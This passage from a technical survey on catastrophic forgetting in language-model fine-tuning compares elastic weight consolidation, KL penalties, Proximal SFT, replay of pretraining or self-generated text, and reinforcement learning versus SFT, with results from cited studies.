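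To find out why elastic weight consolidation (EWC) fell short, Kirkpatrick and colleagues added random noise to the weights of a network that had learned one game. Noise that mostly spared the weights with high Fisher values did less harm than noise spread evenly, so the Fisher values do carry information about importance. But noise confined to changes that, according to the Fisher estimate, would not affect the output did as much harm as the noise that mostly spared the high-Fisher weights. EWC had evidently underestimated the importance of some weights and left them too free to move.

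### Penalising changes in the outputs directly

A developer can avoid this approximation by comparing outputs directly. *Learning without Forgetting* (Li and Hoiem, 2016) did this for image classifiers whose old training images were no longer available. Li and Hoiem ran the new images through the original network and recorded the probability it gave each old class. For example, a photograph of a bird received a probability for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They then trained the network on the new labels, with a second loss term that penalised differences between its current probabilities for the old classes and the recorded ones.

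The second term is a cross-entropy, which equals the KL divergence plus a constant. Before comparing the two sets of probabilities, Li and Hoiem took the square root of each one and rescaled the results to sum to 1, which gives unlikely classes more influence. For example, (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) becomes (0.52, 0.28, 0.20). Other ways of comparing the outputs worked about as well.

Li and Hoiem mostly used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that was about 57% accurate on ImageNet. After it learned to classify indoor scenes, its ImageNet accuracy was 55.9% with their method and 53.9% with ordinary fine-tuning. Their method was also slightly more accurate on the scenes, at 64.5% against 63.7%. A squared-distance penalty on the weights gave a worse trade-off between the old and new tasks. Their explanation is that many small changes in the weights can together change the output a lot.

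Learning without Forgetting compares old and new outputs only on the new images, so it works less well when these look nothing like the old ones. When AlexNet was trained on handwritten digits with this method, its ImageNet accuracy fell to 49.8%, compared with 47.0% after ordinary fine-tuning and 57.0% after training on the old and new images together.

Language models face the same problem. The usual equivalent is a KL penalty against the reference model, computed at each token of the demonstrations. If the demonstrations are all mathematics in English, the model's French can deteriorate without directly raising the penalty. Developers who have suitable old text can apply the penalty to that as well, which combines it with replay. (Some safety researchers concentrate the penalty on the first few tokens of a response.)

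A KL penalty sometimes works well even without old text. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) tested one in LoRA fine-tuning. With a coefficient of 0.001, the penalty substantially reduced forgetting, and the model learned the new material at least as well as it did without the penalty. Stronger penalties almost eliminated forgetting but impaired new learning.

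### Proximal SFT

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) had much less success with a KL penalty in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They trained all the weights of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, on long worked solutions to mathematics problems. Ordinary SFT reduced its score on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, from 73.9 to 54.4. With a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.5, the score still fell to 55.4.

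Their alternative, Proximal SFT, borrows a device called clipping from the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO. For each demonstration token, let r be the current model's probability for it divided by that of a recent copy of the model. Training maximises the average of

min(r, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε))

where "clip" replaces any value outside the given range with the nearest limit. The expression simplifies to min(r, 1 + ε). While r is below 1 + ε, the token pulls on the weights much as it does in ordinary SFT. Above that limit its gradient is zero.

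Zhu and colleagues set ε to 0.28. A token that starts with probability 0.10 therefore stops contributing once its probability reaches 0.128, until the training program replaces the copy with the current model. In the main experiments, it did this every eight steps. If no step overshoots the limit, raising the probability to 0.90 takes nine of these eight-step rounds. The tokens that reached the limit were mostly words such as "wait" and "alternatively", typical of long written reasoning.

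| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Six mathematics tests | Seven other tests | IFEval (one of the seven) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 38.0 | 59.9 | 73.9 |
| SFT | 48.0 | 57.9 | 54.4 |
| SFT with KL penalty | 47.1 | 57.4 | 55.4 |
| Proximal SFT | 47.0 | 61.3 | 73.0 |
| Brief SFT, then Proximal SFT | 48.2 | 58.5 | 55.1 |

Proximal SFT preserved instruction-following but scored about one point lower in mathematics. Nearly four-fifths of its lead over SFT on the seven other tests came from IFEval, and a brief phase of ordinary SFT beforehand removed most of that lead. Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar pattern on IFEval, falling from 78.1 to 33.5 after SFT and to 69.8 after Proximal SFT. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 50.6 after SFT and 88.5 after Proximal SFT.

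Because the comparison copy is updated during training, Proximal SFT limits how fast the model changes rather than how far it ends up from where it started. Zhu and colleagues also tried keeping the copy fixed. The IFEval score then rose to 76.5, but the score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, reached only 13.0, compared with 11.3 before training and 22.1 after SFT. Keeping the 7-billion-parameter model close to its starting point thus preserved its ability to follow instructions but prevented most of the improvement in mathematics.

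The size of the training steps may explain much of the benefit. In the main comparison, SFT used a learning rate 20 times that of Proximal SFT, although with larger batches. When Zhu and colleagues cut SFT's learning rate to a quarter, its IFEval score rose to 68.9, closing more than three-quarters of the gap, while its AIME score fell by less than a point.

They also tested whether Proximal SFT leaves a model better prepared for preference training. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model with 4 billion parameters, on the preferred responses in a preference dataset, then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO). On Arena-Hard, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to a baseline's, the SFT model scored 17.9 before DPO and 26.5 after it. The Proximal SFT model started lower, at 11.4, but finished at 36.4. Doubling the length of Proximal SFT raised the score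 before DPO to 17.4 but lowered the score after DPO to 30.2.

Zhu and colleagues attribute this to variety in the model's outputs. After ordinary SFT the model's responses are nearly deterministic, so preference training has less variety to learn from. The judge was a Qwen model, so the absolute scores mean less than the differences between them. Still, the results suggest that a model that fits its demonstrations less closely can be a better starting point for preference training.

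### Fisher values for billions of weights

EWC takes far more memory than clipping. *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning* (2026) points out that it requires a frozen copy of the old model and one Fisher value per weight, which is often infeasible for large models. For a model with 7 billion weights, that means 14 billion extra numbers, even without storing the full Fisher matrix, which would have 49 billion billion entries. The paper instead applies the Fisher penalty to the change that a shared LoRA module makes to each weight matrix.

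Computing the values exactly also takes a lot of compute, because it requires a separate gradient for every possible output. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would need 100,000 gradients at each position in the text. In *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, van de Ven (2025) compared the exact calculation with common shortcuts on small image classifiers. On the harder of two benchmarks, EWC reached 84.9% accuracy with exact values, and 84.6% when those values were computed from only 500 old examples per task. The shortcuts gave 83.3% to 83.8%, and training without EWC gave 69.5%. To reduce computation, he recommends using fewer examples rather than a cruder formula.

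Training algorithms often keep a running average of squared gradients, which can stand in for Fisher values and takes less computation to obtain. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) used these averages and found that they worked significantly better than giving every weight the same importance. But the networks in its EWC tests had at most about 2 million weights. Anyone fine-tuning a downloaded language model would also need the averages from the end of pretraining, which developers seldom release.

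Without the pretraining text, a developer must estimate importance from other data. *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2* (2025) used questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic subjects, to protect the domain knowledge of Google's Gemma2 model. Fisher values from such questions reflect the abilities the questions exercise, so a weight that matters only for writing dialogue could receive a low value and change freely.

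### Choosing the strength

Bayes' rule suggests a penalty strength based on the amounts of old and new data, but in practice researchers tune it, and a value that works in one experiment may be useless in another. In van de Ven's tests, the best strength was orders of magnitude larger with the most common shortcut for calculating Fisher values than with the exact calculation. *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026) similarly notes that, for a language model, rescaling each task's Fisher values to an average of 1 would change the penalty's effective strength by several orders of magnitude. Kirkpatrick and colleagues used a strength of 400 for the Atari games, while *Stability-Plasticity Balance via Singular-Vector Selection in LLM Continual Learning* (2026) uses 0.5 for its EWC baseline, but we can't compare these numbers without knowing how each group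 calculated and scaled the Fisher values.

Raising the strength does not always help much either. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT on four tasks in sequence with EWC. Increasing the strength from 100 to 5,000 reduced average forgetting only from 16.4% to 15.5%. Average forgetting with LoRA was 0.6%, but its final average accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 67.0% for EWC at the highest strength. The runs used different random seeds, so the comparison is rough. Even so, LoRA must have learned the tasks less well in the first place, because it forgot less and still finished with lower accuracy.

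*From Weights to Features* (2026) also argues that EWC can reduce forgetting simply by preventing the model from learning. It adds that each weight contributes to many concepts, so penalising changes to a weight protects concepts the new task needs to change as well as those it should preserve. The paper instead proposes penalising changes in features that a separate network, a sparse autoencoder, extracts from the model's internal activity. The method lets each feature change by a set amount without penalty and requires a minimum amount of new learning.

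## The case for training on pretraining data during fine-tuning

Replay mixes some of the old training data into fine-tuning, whereas elastic weight consolidation uses a quadratic penalty in place of that data. The rationale for replay is that a model forgets because the fine-tuning loss does not otherwise depend on how well it still predicts the old text.

The earliest experiments gave evidence for training on old data alongside new, since McCloskey and Cohen's network retained its first list of sums only when it learned both lists together. But pretraining now uses trillions of tokens, too many to repeat each time someone fine-tunes a model, so replaying pretraining data is practical only if a small sample is enough. Anyone without access to the pretraining data also needs a substitute for it.

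### Two forms of the replay loss

Replay adds a term to the training loss:

total loss = loss on the demonstrations + λ × replay loss

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, compare two versions of the replay loss. One is the ordinary next-token loss on old text. The other is the KL divergence between the reference model's predictions and the current model's, computed at each token of the old text:

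KL replay loss = Σₜ D(reference predictions at t ‖ current predictions at t)

The KL version uses the same kind of penalty that Zhu and colleagues tried with little success, but applies it to pretraining text instead of the demonstrations. A KL penalty on the demonstrations counteracts the changes that SFT is supposed to make, while one on pretraining text counteracts only the side effects.

Suppose at some point in a pretraining document the reference model gives three tokens the probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), and fine-tuning has shifted them to (0.46, 0.22, 0.32). The gradient of the KL loss with respect to the tokens' scores is the current probabilities minus the reference ones, (−0.24, 0.02, 0.22), so a training step raises the first token's score and lowers the third's. If fine-tuning had not changed the probabilities, the gradient would be zero, whichever token came next in the document.

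With the next-token loss, by contrast, even an unchanged model receives a gradient, which is (0.7, 0.2, −0.9) if the document continues with the third token. Over a large sample of the text the model was pretrained on, such gradients roughly cancel, because pretraining has brought this loss close to its minimum. They may not cancel on unfamiliar text, from which the model learns something new.

Marek and colleagues show that the two losses have the same average gradient when the reference model generated the text. The next-token loss gives a noisier gradient because it uses only the sampled token as its target at each position, while the KL loss uses the reference model's full set of probabilities. However, the KL loss also requires running the reference model on the replay text.

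### One per cent of old text

Developers often mix old and new text in one dataset instead of computing two losses. If a share p of the examples is old, the average loss is (1 − p) × new loss + p × old loss. This is the same objective with λ = p/(1 − p), so a 1% share gives a λ of about 0.01.

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, measured how small the share of pretraining data can be. They pretrained five models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, using 100 tokens of web text per parameter. They then fine-tuned each model on 12 kinds of text, including emails, computer code and mathematics exercises. Across 1,500 runs, they varied the amount of fine-tuning text from 300,000 to 30 million tokens and the share of pretraining data from zero to 5%. From each run, they used the checkpoint with the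 lowest loss on held-out fine-tuning text.

For each kind of text, they fitted a formula for the pretraining loss after fine-tuning:

L = L₀ + A × Dᵝ / ((1 + Bp)N)ᵅ + E

L₀ is the pretraining loss before fine-tuning, D is the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens and N is the number of parameters. A, B, E, α and β are constants fitted separately for each kind of text. Forgetting decreases with N and increases with D, because a larger dataset takes more steps to learn and the model drifts further. In the formula, a replay share of p reduces forgetting by as much as making the model 1 + Bp times larger. For scientific papers B is 544, so 1% replay has the same effect as making the model 6.4 times larger.

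Based on the fitted constants, fine-tuning the smallest model on 30 million tokens of scientific papers should raise its pretraining loss by about 0.7 nats without replay and about 0.2 nats with 1% replay. For the largest model, the increases are about 0.11 and 0.07 nats. The constant E accounts for about 0.06 nats of each increase and would remain even if all the fine-tuning text were pretraining data. Bethune and colleagues attribute it to the learning rate, which was lowered by the end of pretraining and then raised for fine-tuning, undoing some of the benefit of lowering it.

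The benefit depends heavily on the new text. By the same formula, 1% replay divides the rest of the increase by about 28 for mathematics exercises, 4 for scientific papers and 2 for Wikipedia. Mathematics exercises differ most from web text and cause the most forgetting without replay, while Wikipedia is similar to web text. Bethune and colleagues' headline claim that 1% "prevents" forgetting is therefore a little too strong for small models. The formula is accurate, though: when they fitted it only to smaller models and datasets, it predicted the pretraining loss of the larger ones with an average error below 1%.

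One per cent is also a small amount in absolute terms. In one run, the model had seen only about 600,000 tokens of old text when it reached its best loss on the new text. Bethune and colleagues then limited the supply of old text so that the smallest model had to reuse it. A small supply was enough for short runs, but in long runs the model began to memorise it and forgot more of everything else.

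These experiments used plain documents rather than demonstrations, and they measured forgetting by loss, which can stay low even when a model has forgotten some facts. They show that training on a little old text keeps a model good at predicting old text, but they don't show that the same amount preserves a chat model's ability to reason or follow instructions.

### Gains on the new task

Bethune and colleagues found that replay barely raised loss on the new text, even though it uses training steps on unrelated text. When new text was scarce, replay sometimes lowered that loss slightly. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found much larger gains.

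Kotha and Liang trained models with 150 million parameters on 4 billion tokens in total. Only 4 million distinct tokens came from the target domain, and the rest was general web text. They used three target domains: Flan (instruction following), FineMath (mathematics) and StarCoder (code). For the baseline, they pretrained on web text and then fine-tuned on several repetitions of the target data alone, tuning the learning rate and the number of repetitions. In the replay runs, they mixed fresh web text into the fine-tuning data and shortened pretraining to keep the total number of steps the same.

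The gains are in data efficiency, so a gain of 2 means the baseline would need twice as much target data to reach the same loss on held-out target text. With the best share of replay, the gain was 1.87 for Flan, 1.49 for FineMath and 1.09 for StarCoder. The web text excluded code, so StarCoder was the domain least like the replayed text, and it tolerated less replay than the others.

Kotha and Liang tested replay shares from 25% to 87.5%, all far larger than 1%. For a fixed amount of target data, a share p multiplies the number of fine-tuning steps by 1/(1 − p), so 25% adds a third and 87.5% makes training eight times as long. A developer who only wants to preserve old abilities may need much less replay than one who also wants to improve the new skill.

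Kotha and Liang offer two possible explanations for the gains. First, the training loss jumps during the first steps of fine-tuning, and replay may soften the jump or allow more time to recover. Second, replay may reduce overfitting. They illustrate this with a linear regression in 400 dimensions, where a model first fits plentiful old data and then a few noisy new points. Without replay, the model fits the noise in those points, and adding old data to the second fit reduces the error.

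A suitable penalty worked even better than replay in this regression. Kotha and Liang took weight decay to be the natural equivalent for a language model, but tuning it barely improved the loss. L2-SP, which penalises distance from the pretrained weights, may be a closer match, because the regression penalty applied to the size of the correction to the pretrained solution, not the size of the weights. If so, a penalty could still give a language model the same gain, even though weight decay didn't.

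They also tested replay on larger models. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on recorded demonstrations of people using websites. Without replay, the model reached 32.86% accuracy. Mixing in general instruction-following data improved accuracy by up to 4.5%, more than mixing in demonstrations from a different web-browsing dataset. In a second test, they trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 200 million tokens of Basque, which makes up 0.035% of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. Replaying general web text improved accuracy on a Basque commonsense test by up to 2%.

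Kotha and Liang replayed text like that used in pretraining only in the Basque test. In the web-browsing test, they replayed examples resembling the data that had turned the base model into an assistant. In both tests, they chose replay data to approximate the data from the most recent stage of training, which is a reasonable rule for anyone fine-tuning a finished chat model.

### Text sampled from the model itself

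A language model can generate text that resembles its training data, so its own output can serve as replay data. Marek and colleagues first tried this with a 2-million-parameter model that learned four tasks in sequence: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits and adding modulo 1,000. With ordinary training, accuracy on each old task collapsed as the model learned the next. When they froze a copy of the model before each new task and used it to generate examples of the earlier tasks for replay, the model forgot nothing.

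They then pretrained a model with 205 million parameters on 30 billion tokens of educational web pages and fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematical web text. With full fine-tuning, the model learned the mathematics well, but its pretraining loss increased. KL replay with a λ of 10 produced the least forgetting, whether the replayed text was real or generated by the model. Next-token replay was only slightly worse.

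LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning in this experiment but forgot more, whereas Biderman and colleagues found that it learned less and forgot less with Llama 2. Marek and colleagues conclude that learning less doesn't guarantee forgetting less. The comparison may be unfair to LoRA because they used the same low learning rate of 0.00001 for every method, and Thinking Machines found that LoRA needs a much higher rate than full fine-tuning. A higher rate would probably have helped LoRA learn, but it might also have increased forgetting, so it is unclear how the methods would have compared if each learning rate had been tuned.

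Generating replay from a chat model is harder, because developers usually train it to produce only the assistant's side of a conversation. Marek and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the marker that opens a document in pretraining. The model produced what looked like ordinary pretraining text, including the start of a clinical trial report, an essay on Cinderella and a Python program.

They used such samples while fine-tuning the model on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. For comparison, they replayed pretraining data from Olmo 3, an openly documented model, because Llama's own data is not public. They measured forgetting as the change in average accuracy on three multiple-choice tests of science, common sense and general knowledge.

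KL replay almost eliminated forgetting with either source of text. Next-token replay on the Olmo data caused more forgetting than no replay. Marek and colleagues suggest that with the next-token loss, the model had to learn an unfamiliar distribution as well as Verilog, whereas the KL loss only trained it to keep its predictions on the same documents. A developer who lacks the original data should therefore be wary of simply adding public web text to the fine-tuning mixture. The Basque result doesn't contradict this, because Kotha and Liang measured accuracy in Basque, not what Llama had forgotten.

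Self-generated replay has limits that these tests would not reveal. A fact that appears in one document in a million will rarely appear in a modest sample, so replay may not protect it directly. Text that resembles web pages also gives the model little practice at conversation or following instructions, which the three tests did not measure.

Some forgetting may be preventable without any old text. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) froze different parts of models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found that forgetting was concentrated in the output layer, in the weights for tokens that rarely occur in the new data. A token that never occurs in the new data is never the correct answer, so every gradient it receives lowers its score. These gradients are often tiny, but Adam, the usual training algorithm, enlarges them by dividing each update by the typical size of recent gradients plus a small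 constant, ε.

Raising ε for the output layer alone keeps the updates for rare tokens small. In models of 160 million to 12 billion parameters, this removed between 39.4% and 67.9% of forgetting in the seven settings where training was stable, with no loss of learning on the new data. Combining it with replay removed 79.8% of forgetting in a Qwen model trained on Korean. These results support the idea that models forget because of what the new data leaves out, but also suggest that replay is not the only way to compensate.

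### Small models trained on very many tokens

Replay can preserve old knowledge only if the model can store both old and new knowledge. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that language models store about 2 to 4 bits per parameter. For a fixed amount of compute, pretraining works best with about 7 to 20 tokens per parameter, but developers often train small models for much longer, sometimes on as many as 60,000 tokens per parameter, because small models are cheaper to run. A small model trained for that long may have little capacity left for new knowledge.

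Marek and colleagues tested this with 6-million-parameter models pretrained mainly on English and fine-tuned on Spanish. They pretrained one model on 20 tokens per parameter and another on 17,000. With KL replay, the model with less pretraining improved in Spanish without getting worse in English. The one with more pretraining got worse in one language whenever it improved in the other, and changing λ only altered the balance. In a related experiment, when the penalty was strong, models that were very small or had trained for very long failed to reach a target Spanish loss within 100 passes through the data.

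Larger models forgot less than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss, but replaying pretraining data during fine-tuning reduced forgetting much more than increasing model size did. Replay also allowed a high learning rate without the usual forgetting.

Marek and colleagues did not measure stored information directly, so their results don't prove that capacity is the cause. Most of their experiments also used models with no more than 46 million parameters. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) lists limited capacity as one possible reason why longer pretraining leads to more forgetting, but looks for an explanation in the training process instead.

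The largest current models are probably much further from any such limit. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes an NVIDIA model with 550 billion parameters, pretrained on 20 trillion tokens. That is about 36 tokens per parameter, or roughly 360 counting only the 55 billion parameters the model uses for each token. The capacity limit is a greater concern for small models meant to run on phones and laptops.

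### Putting the new data into pretraining

Developers who control pretraining can also do the reverse of replay by mixing the specialised data into pretraining, then fine-tuning on it as usual. The model begins fine-tuning with some knowledge of the new domain, so fine-tuning has to change it less. The general text should also make the specialised data harder to overfit during pretraining.

Kotha and Liang tested a version of this by moving some of their 4 million target tokens to the earlier part of training. For these experiments, they kept one continuous learning-rate schedule instead of restarting it for fine-tuning. That change alone increased data efficiency by a factor of 2.77 for Flan, 6.37 for FineMath and 9.92 for StarCoder, much more than replay had. The gains below are relative to this stronger baseline.

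| Target data | Gain from replay alone | Gain from the best mix of replay and earlier target data |
|---|---|---|
| Flan | 2.06 | 4.80 |
| FineMath | 1.85 | 2.49 |
| StarCoder | 1.53 | 1.53 |

Earlier exposure helped a great deal with instruction following, somewhat with mathematics and not at all with code. It also reduced forgetting, measured by loss on general web text. Replay became less useful as more of the target data moved earlier in training. With three-quarters of the StarCoder data moved earlier, it no longer helped.

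The size of the specialised dataset limits this approach. In Kotha and Liang's continuous runs, repeating the target data more than about 32 times led to overfitting, so a small dataset can make up only a small part of a long pretraining run. Most organisations also start from a model that someone else pretrained. They can still use replay, which achieved about two-thirds of the best available gain for FineMath and just under half for Flan, measured on a logarithmic scale.

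Open models also blend these stages. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a midtraining stage, between pretraining and SFT, that included instruction data and worked reasoning alongside mathematics, code and question-answer pairs. The developers kept ordinary web pages and scientific PDFs in the mixture to stay close to the pretraining distribution, which amounts to replay. In a comparison of 100-billion-token mixtures, including the instruction and reasoning data raised the model's average benchmark score from 48.8 to 50.7 and its mathematics score from 43.1 to 48.7.

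Keeping web text did not protect every ability equally. A model trained on a test mixture of web text, mathematics, code and reasoning, without question answering or instructions, scored 69.6 on non-scientific multiple-choice questions, compared with 77.4 for the model trained on the final mixture. Olmo 3's "base" model was already trained on instruction data during midtraining, so comparing it before and after SFT would not capture the full effect of learning from demonstrations.

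NVIDIA likewise reused old data before SFT. When it trained Nemotron 3 Ultra to handle very long documents, 54% of the data came from an earlier phase of pretraining, and 8% of the training steps used short sequences to preserve performance on short tasks. The SFT data included safety examples, web searches, command-line sessions and software repairs, all as prompts with responses or records of a model carrying out a task. Kotha and Liang say replay is rare in SFT because developers don't expect it to improve the new task.

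One recent exception is Jupiter-N, a fine-tuned version of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a training mixture that included some of Nemotron's original instruction-following data, which NVIDIA had published, and text that the unmodified model generated. Jupiter-N's developers note that they could direct the generated text toward abilities they wanted to keep, such as chat and reasoning. This addresses a weakness of sampling from an empty prompt, which yields web-like documents and few of the conversations a chat model has to handle.

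## The case for training on the model's own outputs

Jupiter-N's developers used the model's own text to protect old abilities. A further proposal is to have the model learn the new task from its own text as well. On this view, SFT causes forgetting because demonstrations contain wording, and often whole lines of reasoning, that the model would rarely produce. Training on them therefore makes large corrections to the model, many of which concern the demonstrator's style rather than whether the answer is right. A model that learns from its own responses, with a reward or a teacher to identify what is good in them, should need fewer such corrections.

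### Reinforcement learning without a penalty

Much of the evidence comes from comparing SFT with reinforcement learning, the most common form of on-policy training. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned the chat model Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use (turning a user's request into the right software call). In one set of runs, they trained the model to imitate demonstrations. DeepSeek R1 wrote the mathematics demonstrations and GPT-4o wrote the chemistry ones, and the researchers kept only responses with the correct final answer.

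In the other set, the model learned with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which has the model generate a group of responses to each prompt, 64 in these experiments. Training then makes the responses that score above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. Correct responses scored 1 and incorrect ones 0, and no KL penalty held the model near its starting point.

Because the learning rate and other settings affect both learning and forgetting, the researchers trained dozens of models and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved. They measured forgetting on six established tests, including MMLU, IFEval and HumanEval. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task and left the other scores almost unchanged, while SFT reached similar accuracy only with substantial forgetting. The difference was largest in mathematics, where even a small gain from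 SFT came with a steep fall in the other scores. Larger Qwen models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, had the same problem on the chemistry questions. Their general scores started higher but fell a great deal as the models approached high accuracy on the new task.

### Distance on the new task as a predictor of forgetting

To find out what determines forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues needed many runs trained to completion, which would have taken too much compute with language models. They used a small network that classifies handwritten digits as even or odd. The network answers with a digit, and any digit of the right parity is correct, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct for a picture of a 4. Like most requests to a language model, the task has many equally good solutions. They first trained the network on 500 images of digits and 500 of clothing, then fine-tuned it on digits alone and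 measured how much worse it got at recognising clothing.

In one SFT version, every even digit had the label 0 and every odd digit the label 1. Another version chose at random between 0 and 4 for even digits and between 1 and 5 for odd ones. Reinforcement learning rewarded any correct answer. Each method had about 500 runs and checkpoints. Across all of them, forgetting followed a single curve when plotted against

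D(starting model ‖ fine-tuned model), averaged over inputs from the new task.

The curve accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). Reversing the order of the two distributions lowered R² to 0.93. Changes in the network's internal features gave an R² of only 0.52 to 0.55, and the Fisher-weighted change in the weights, which EWC penalises, gave 0.58.

The researchers call this relation an "empirical forgetting law". It is useful in practice because a developer can measure the distance during fine-tuning without any old data. The relation was looser in the language models, with an R² of 0.71, which the researchers attribute to noise in estimating both quantities. They also say that they cannot explain why a large shift on the new task should disrupt old abilities, and that nobody has tested the law on the largest models.

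If distance from the starting model causes forgetting, SFT should cause little forgetting when its labels require only a small change. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this with "oracle" labels. For each image, they calculated which distribution over the correct digits was closest to the starting network's predictions, and drew the labels from it. SFT on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. They also found that SFT on answers from a network already trained with reinforcement learning matched that method's trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting. Off-policy text therefore need not cause much forgetting if it is close to what the model would produce. Oracle labels are easy to calculate when there are ten possible answers, but this method doesn't extend to tasks such as essay writing, where it is impossible to list every correct response.

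This may also explain why Zhu and colleagues' KL penalty barely helped. Unlike oracle labels, a penalty cannot bring the demonstrations closer to the model's own outputs.

### Why on-policy training favours nearby solutions

Suppose again that a model gives three tokens the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and that the first two are both correct answers. If the model samples its own answers and a filter discards the third token, the remaining samples have the distribution (0.78, 0.22, 0). A model that learns this distribution is always right and has moved only 0.11 nats from its original distribution. If an annotator instead happens to use the second token every time, a model that imitates the annotator is also always right, but it has moved 1.61 nats.

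Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, in general, the filtered distribution is the closest to the model's own among all distributions that contain only correct answers. Reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward repeats this filtering many times. The model samples answers, the reward removes the wrong ones, and training moves the model toward those that remain. Under certain conditions, this converges on the closest perfect solution that the model can represent. Neural networks do not generally meet those conditions, so the proof explains a tendency but does not guarantee the result. The proof also uses the distance computed with the fine-tuned model first, whereas forgetting tracked the distance in the opposite order slightly more closely.

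Reinforcement learning also differs from SFT in making wrong answers less likely. Shenfeld and colleagues tested the two differences separately in the chemistry task. A version of reinforcement learning that used only correct responses, which amounts to SFT on correct answers the model has just written, retained about as much as GRPO. SimPO, an off-policy method that learns from good and bad responses by other models, behaved like ordinary SFT. The benefit therefore seems to come from training on the model's own outputs.

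The same mechanism limits what on-policy training can teach. It can only reward responses that the model produces, so a model that cannot begin a task may learn nothing, while a demonstration would at least show it one solution.

### A second comparison and a weaker correlation

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that on-policy text reduces forgetting, but explains it differently. The researchers used Llama 3 chat models with 1 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 chat models with 1.5 and 7 billion. Each model learned one of three tasks: following explicit instructions (IFEval), answering academic questions (MMLU), or combining given numbers to reach a target (Countdown). The demonstrations were correct responses by Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers measured forgetting as the average loss of accuracy on the remaining tasks, harder mathematics problems and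 two tests of safety behaviour.

| Model and new task | SFT: points gained on new task | SFT: points lost elsewhere | GRPO: points gained on new task | GRPO: points lost elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
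| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

A negative loss means the model improved. These GRPO runs included a small KL penalty, but removing it made little difference except when the Llama models learned IFEval. Models trained with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm, usually learned less than those trained with GRPO but forgot far less than those trained with SFT.

Chen and colleagues start from a puzzle about the two directions of KL divergence. SFT minimises D(target ‖ model), which penalises the model for assigning low probability to anything in the demonstrations. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises D(model ‖ target), which penalises the model for producing outputs the target would not. It is usually assumed that the first makes a model cover every peak of the target distribution, while the second lets it drop one peak in favour of another, so reinforcement learning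 should cause more forgetting.

Chen and colleagues tested this with simulated bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. When the model was a single bell curve, the usual assumption held. By the time the model had gained 0.9 in overlap with the new task, the stand-in for reinforcement learning had lost 0.70 of its overlap with the old one, and the stand-in for SFT had lost 0.64. When the model had two peaks, SFT took probability away from the old peak to cover the new task and lost 0.12 of the old overlap, while reinforcement learning moved the second peak to the new task and left the first largely intact. They argue that a pretrained language model is more like the two-peaked model because it already has many kinds of behaviour. When they placed the new task further from the model's second peak, reinforcement learning began to cause forgetting as well.

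Their results only partly support the KL law. Across their models, methods and tasks, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was 0.52, which gives a straight-line fit an R² of 0.27. Shenfeld and colleagues reported 0.71, but they fitted a curve. Llama 1B moved 70.6 nats when it learned Countdown by reinforcement learning and forgot nothing, while Qwen 1.5B moved only 3.0 nats when trained to imitate its own correct answers to MMLU questions and lost 14 points elsewhere. Combining tasks with such different scales probably weakens the correlation. Within each task, reinforcement learning always had the smallest KL divergence and the least forgetting, but KL divergence did not reliably rank the different kinds of SFT by forgetting.

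That Qwen run is hard to reconcile with the whole view, because the model was trained on its own text. By the argument from the three tokens, a model's own filtered answers should lead to the nearest solution. Chen and colleagues had each model write five responses per prompt before training and then fine-tuned it on the correct ones. Both small models forgot more on MMLU this way than when they imitated the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Qwen lost 14.0 points rather than 11.9, and Llama 1B lost 34.6 rather than 28.9.

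However, the responses were fixed, and the model trained on them twice. As its weights changed, the responses became less typical of what it would write, and nothing corrected the model if it moved too far. When the researchers had the two Qwen models write new responses at the start of each pass, SFT reached at least roughly the same accuracy as with the larger model's demonstrations, with little or no forgetting. This requires less text generation than full reinforcement learning, which generates text at every step. Cutting the learning rate to one-tenth also reduced forgetting, but the models learned the new task less well. Other researchers have since rerun such comparisons with retuned SFT to check whether the training settings, rather than the text, cause the forgetting.

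### Learning on-policy from demonstrations

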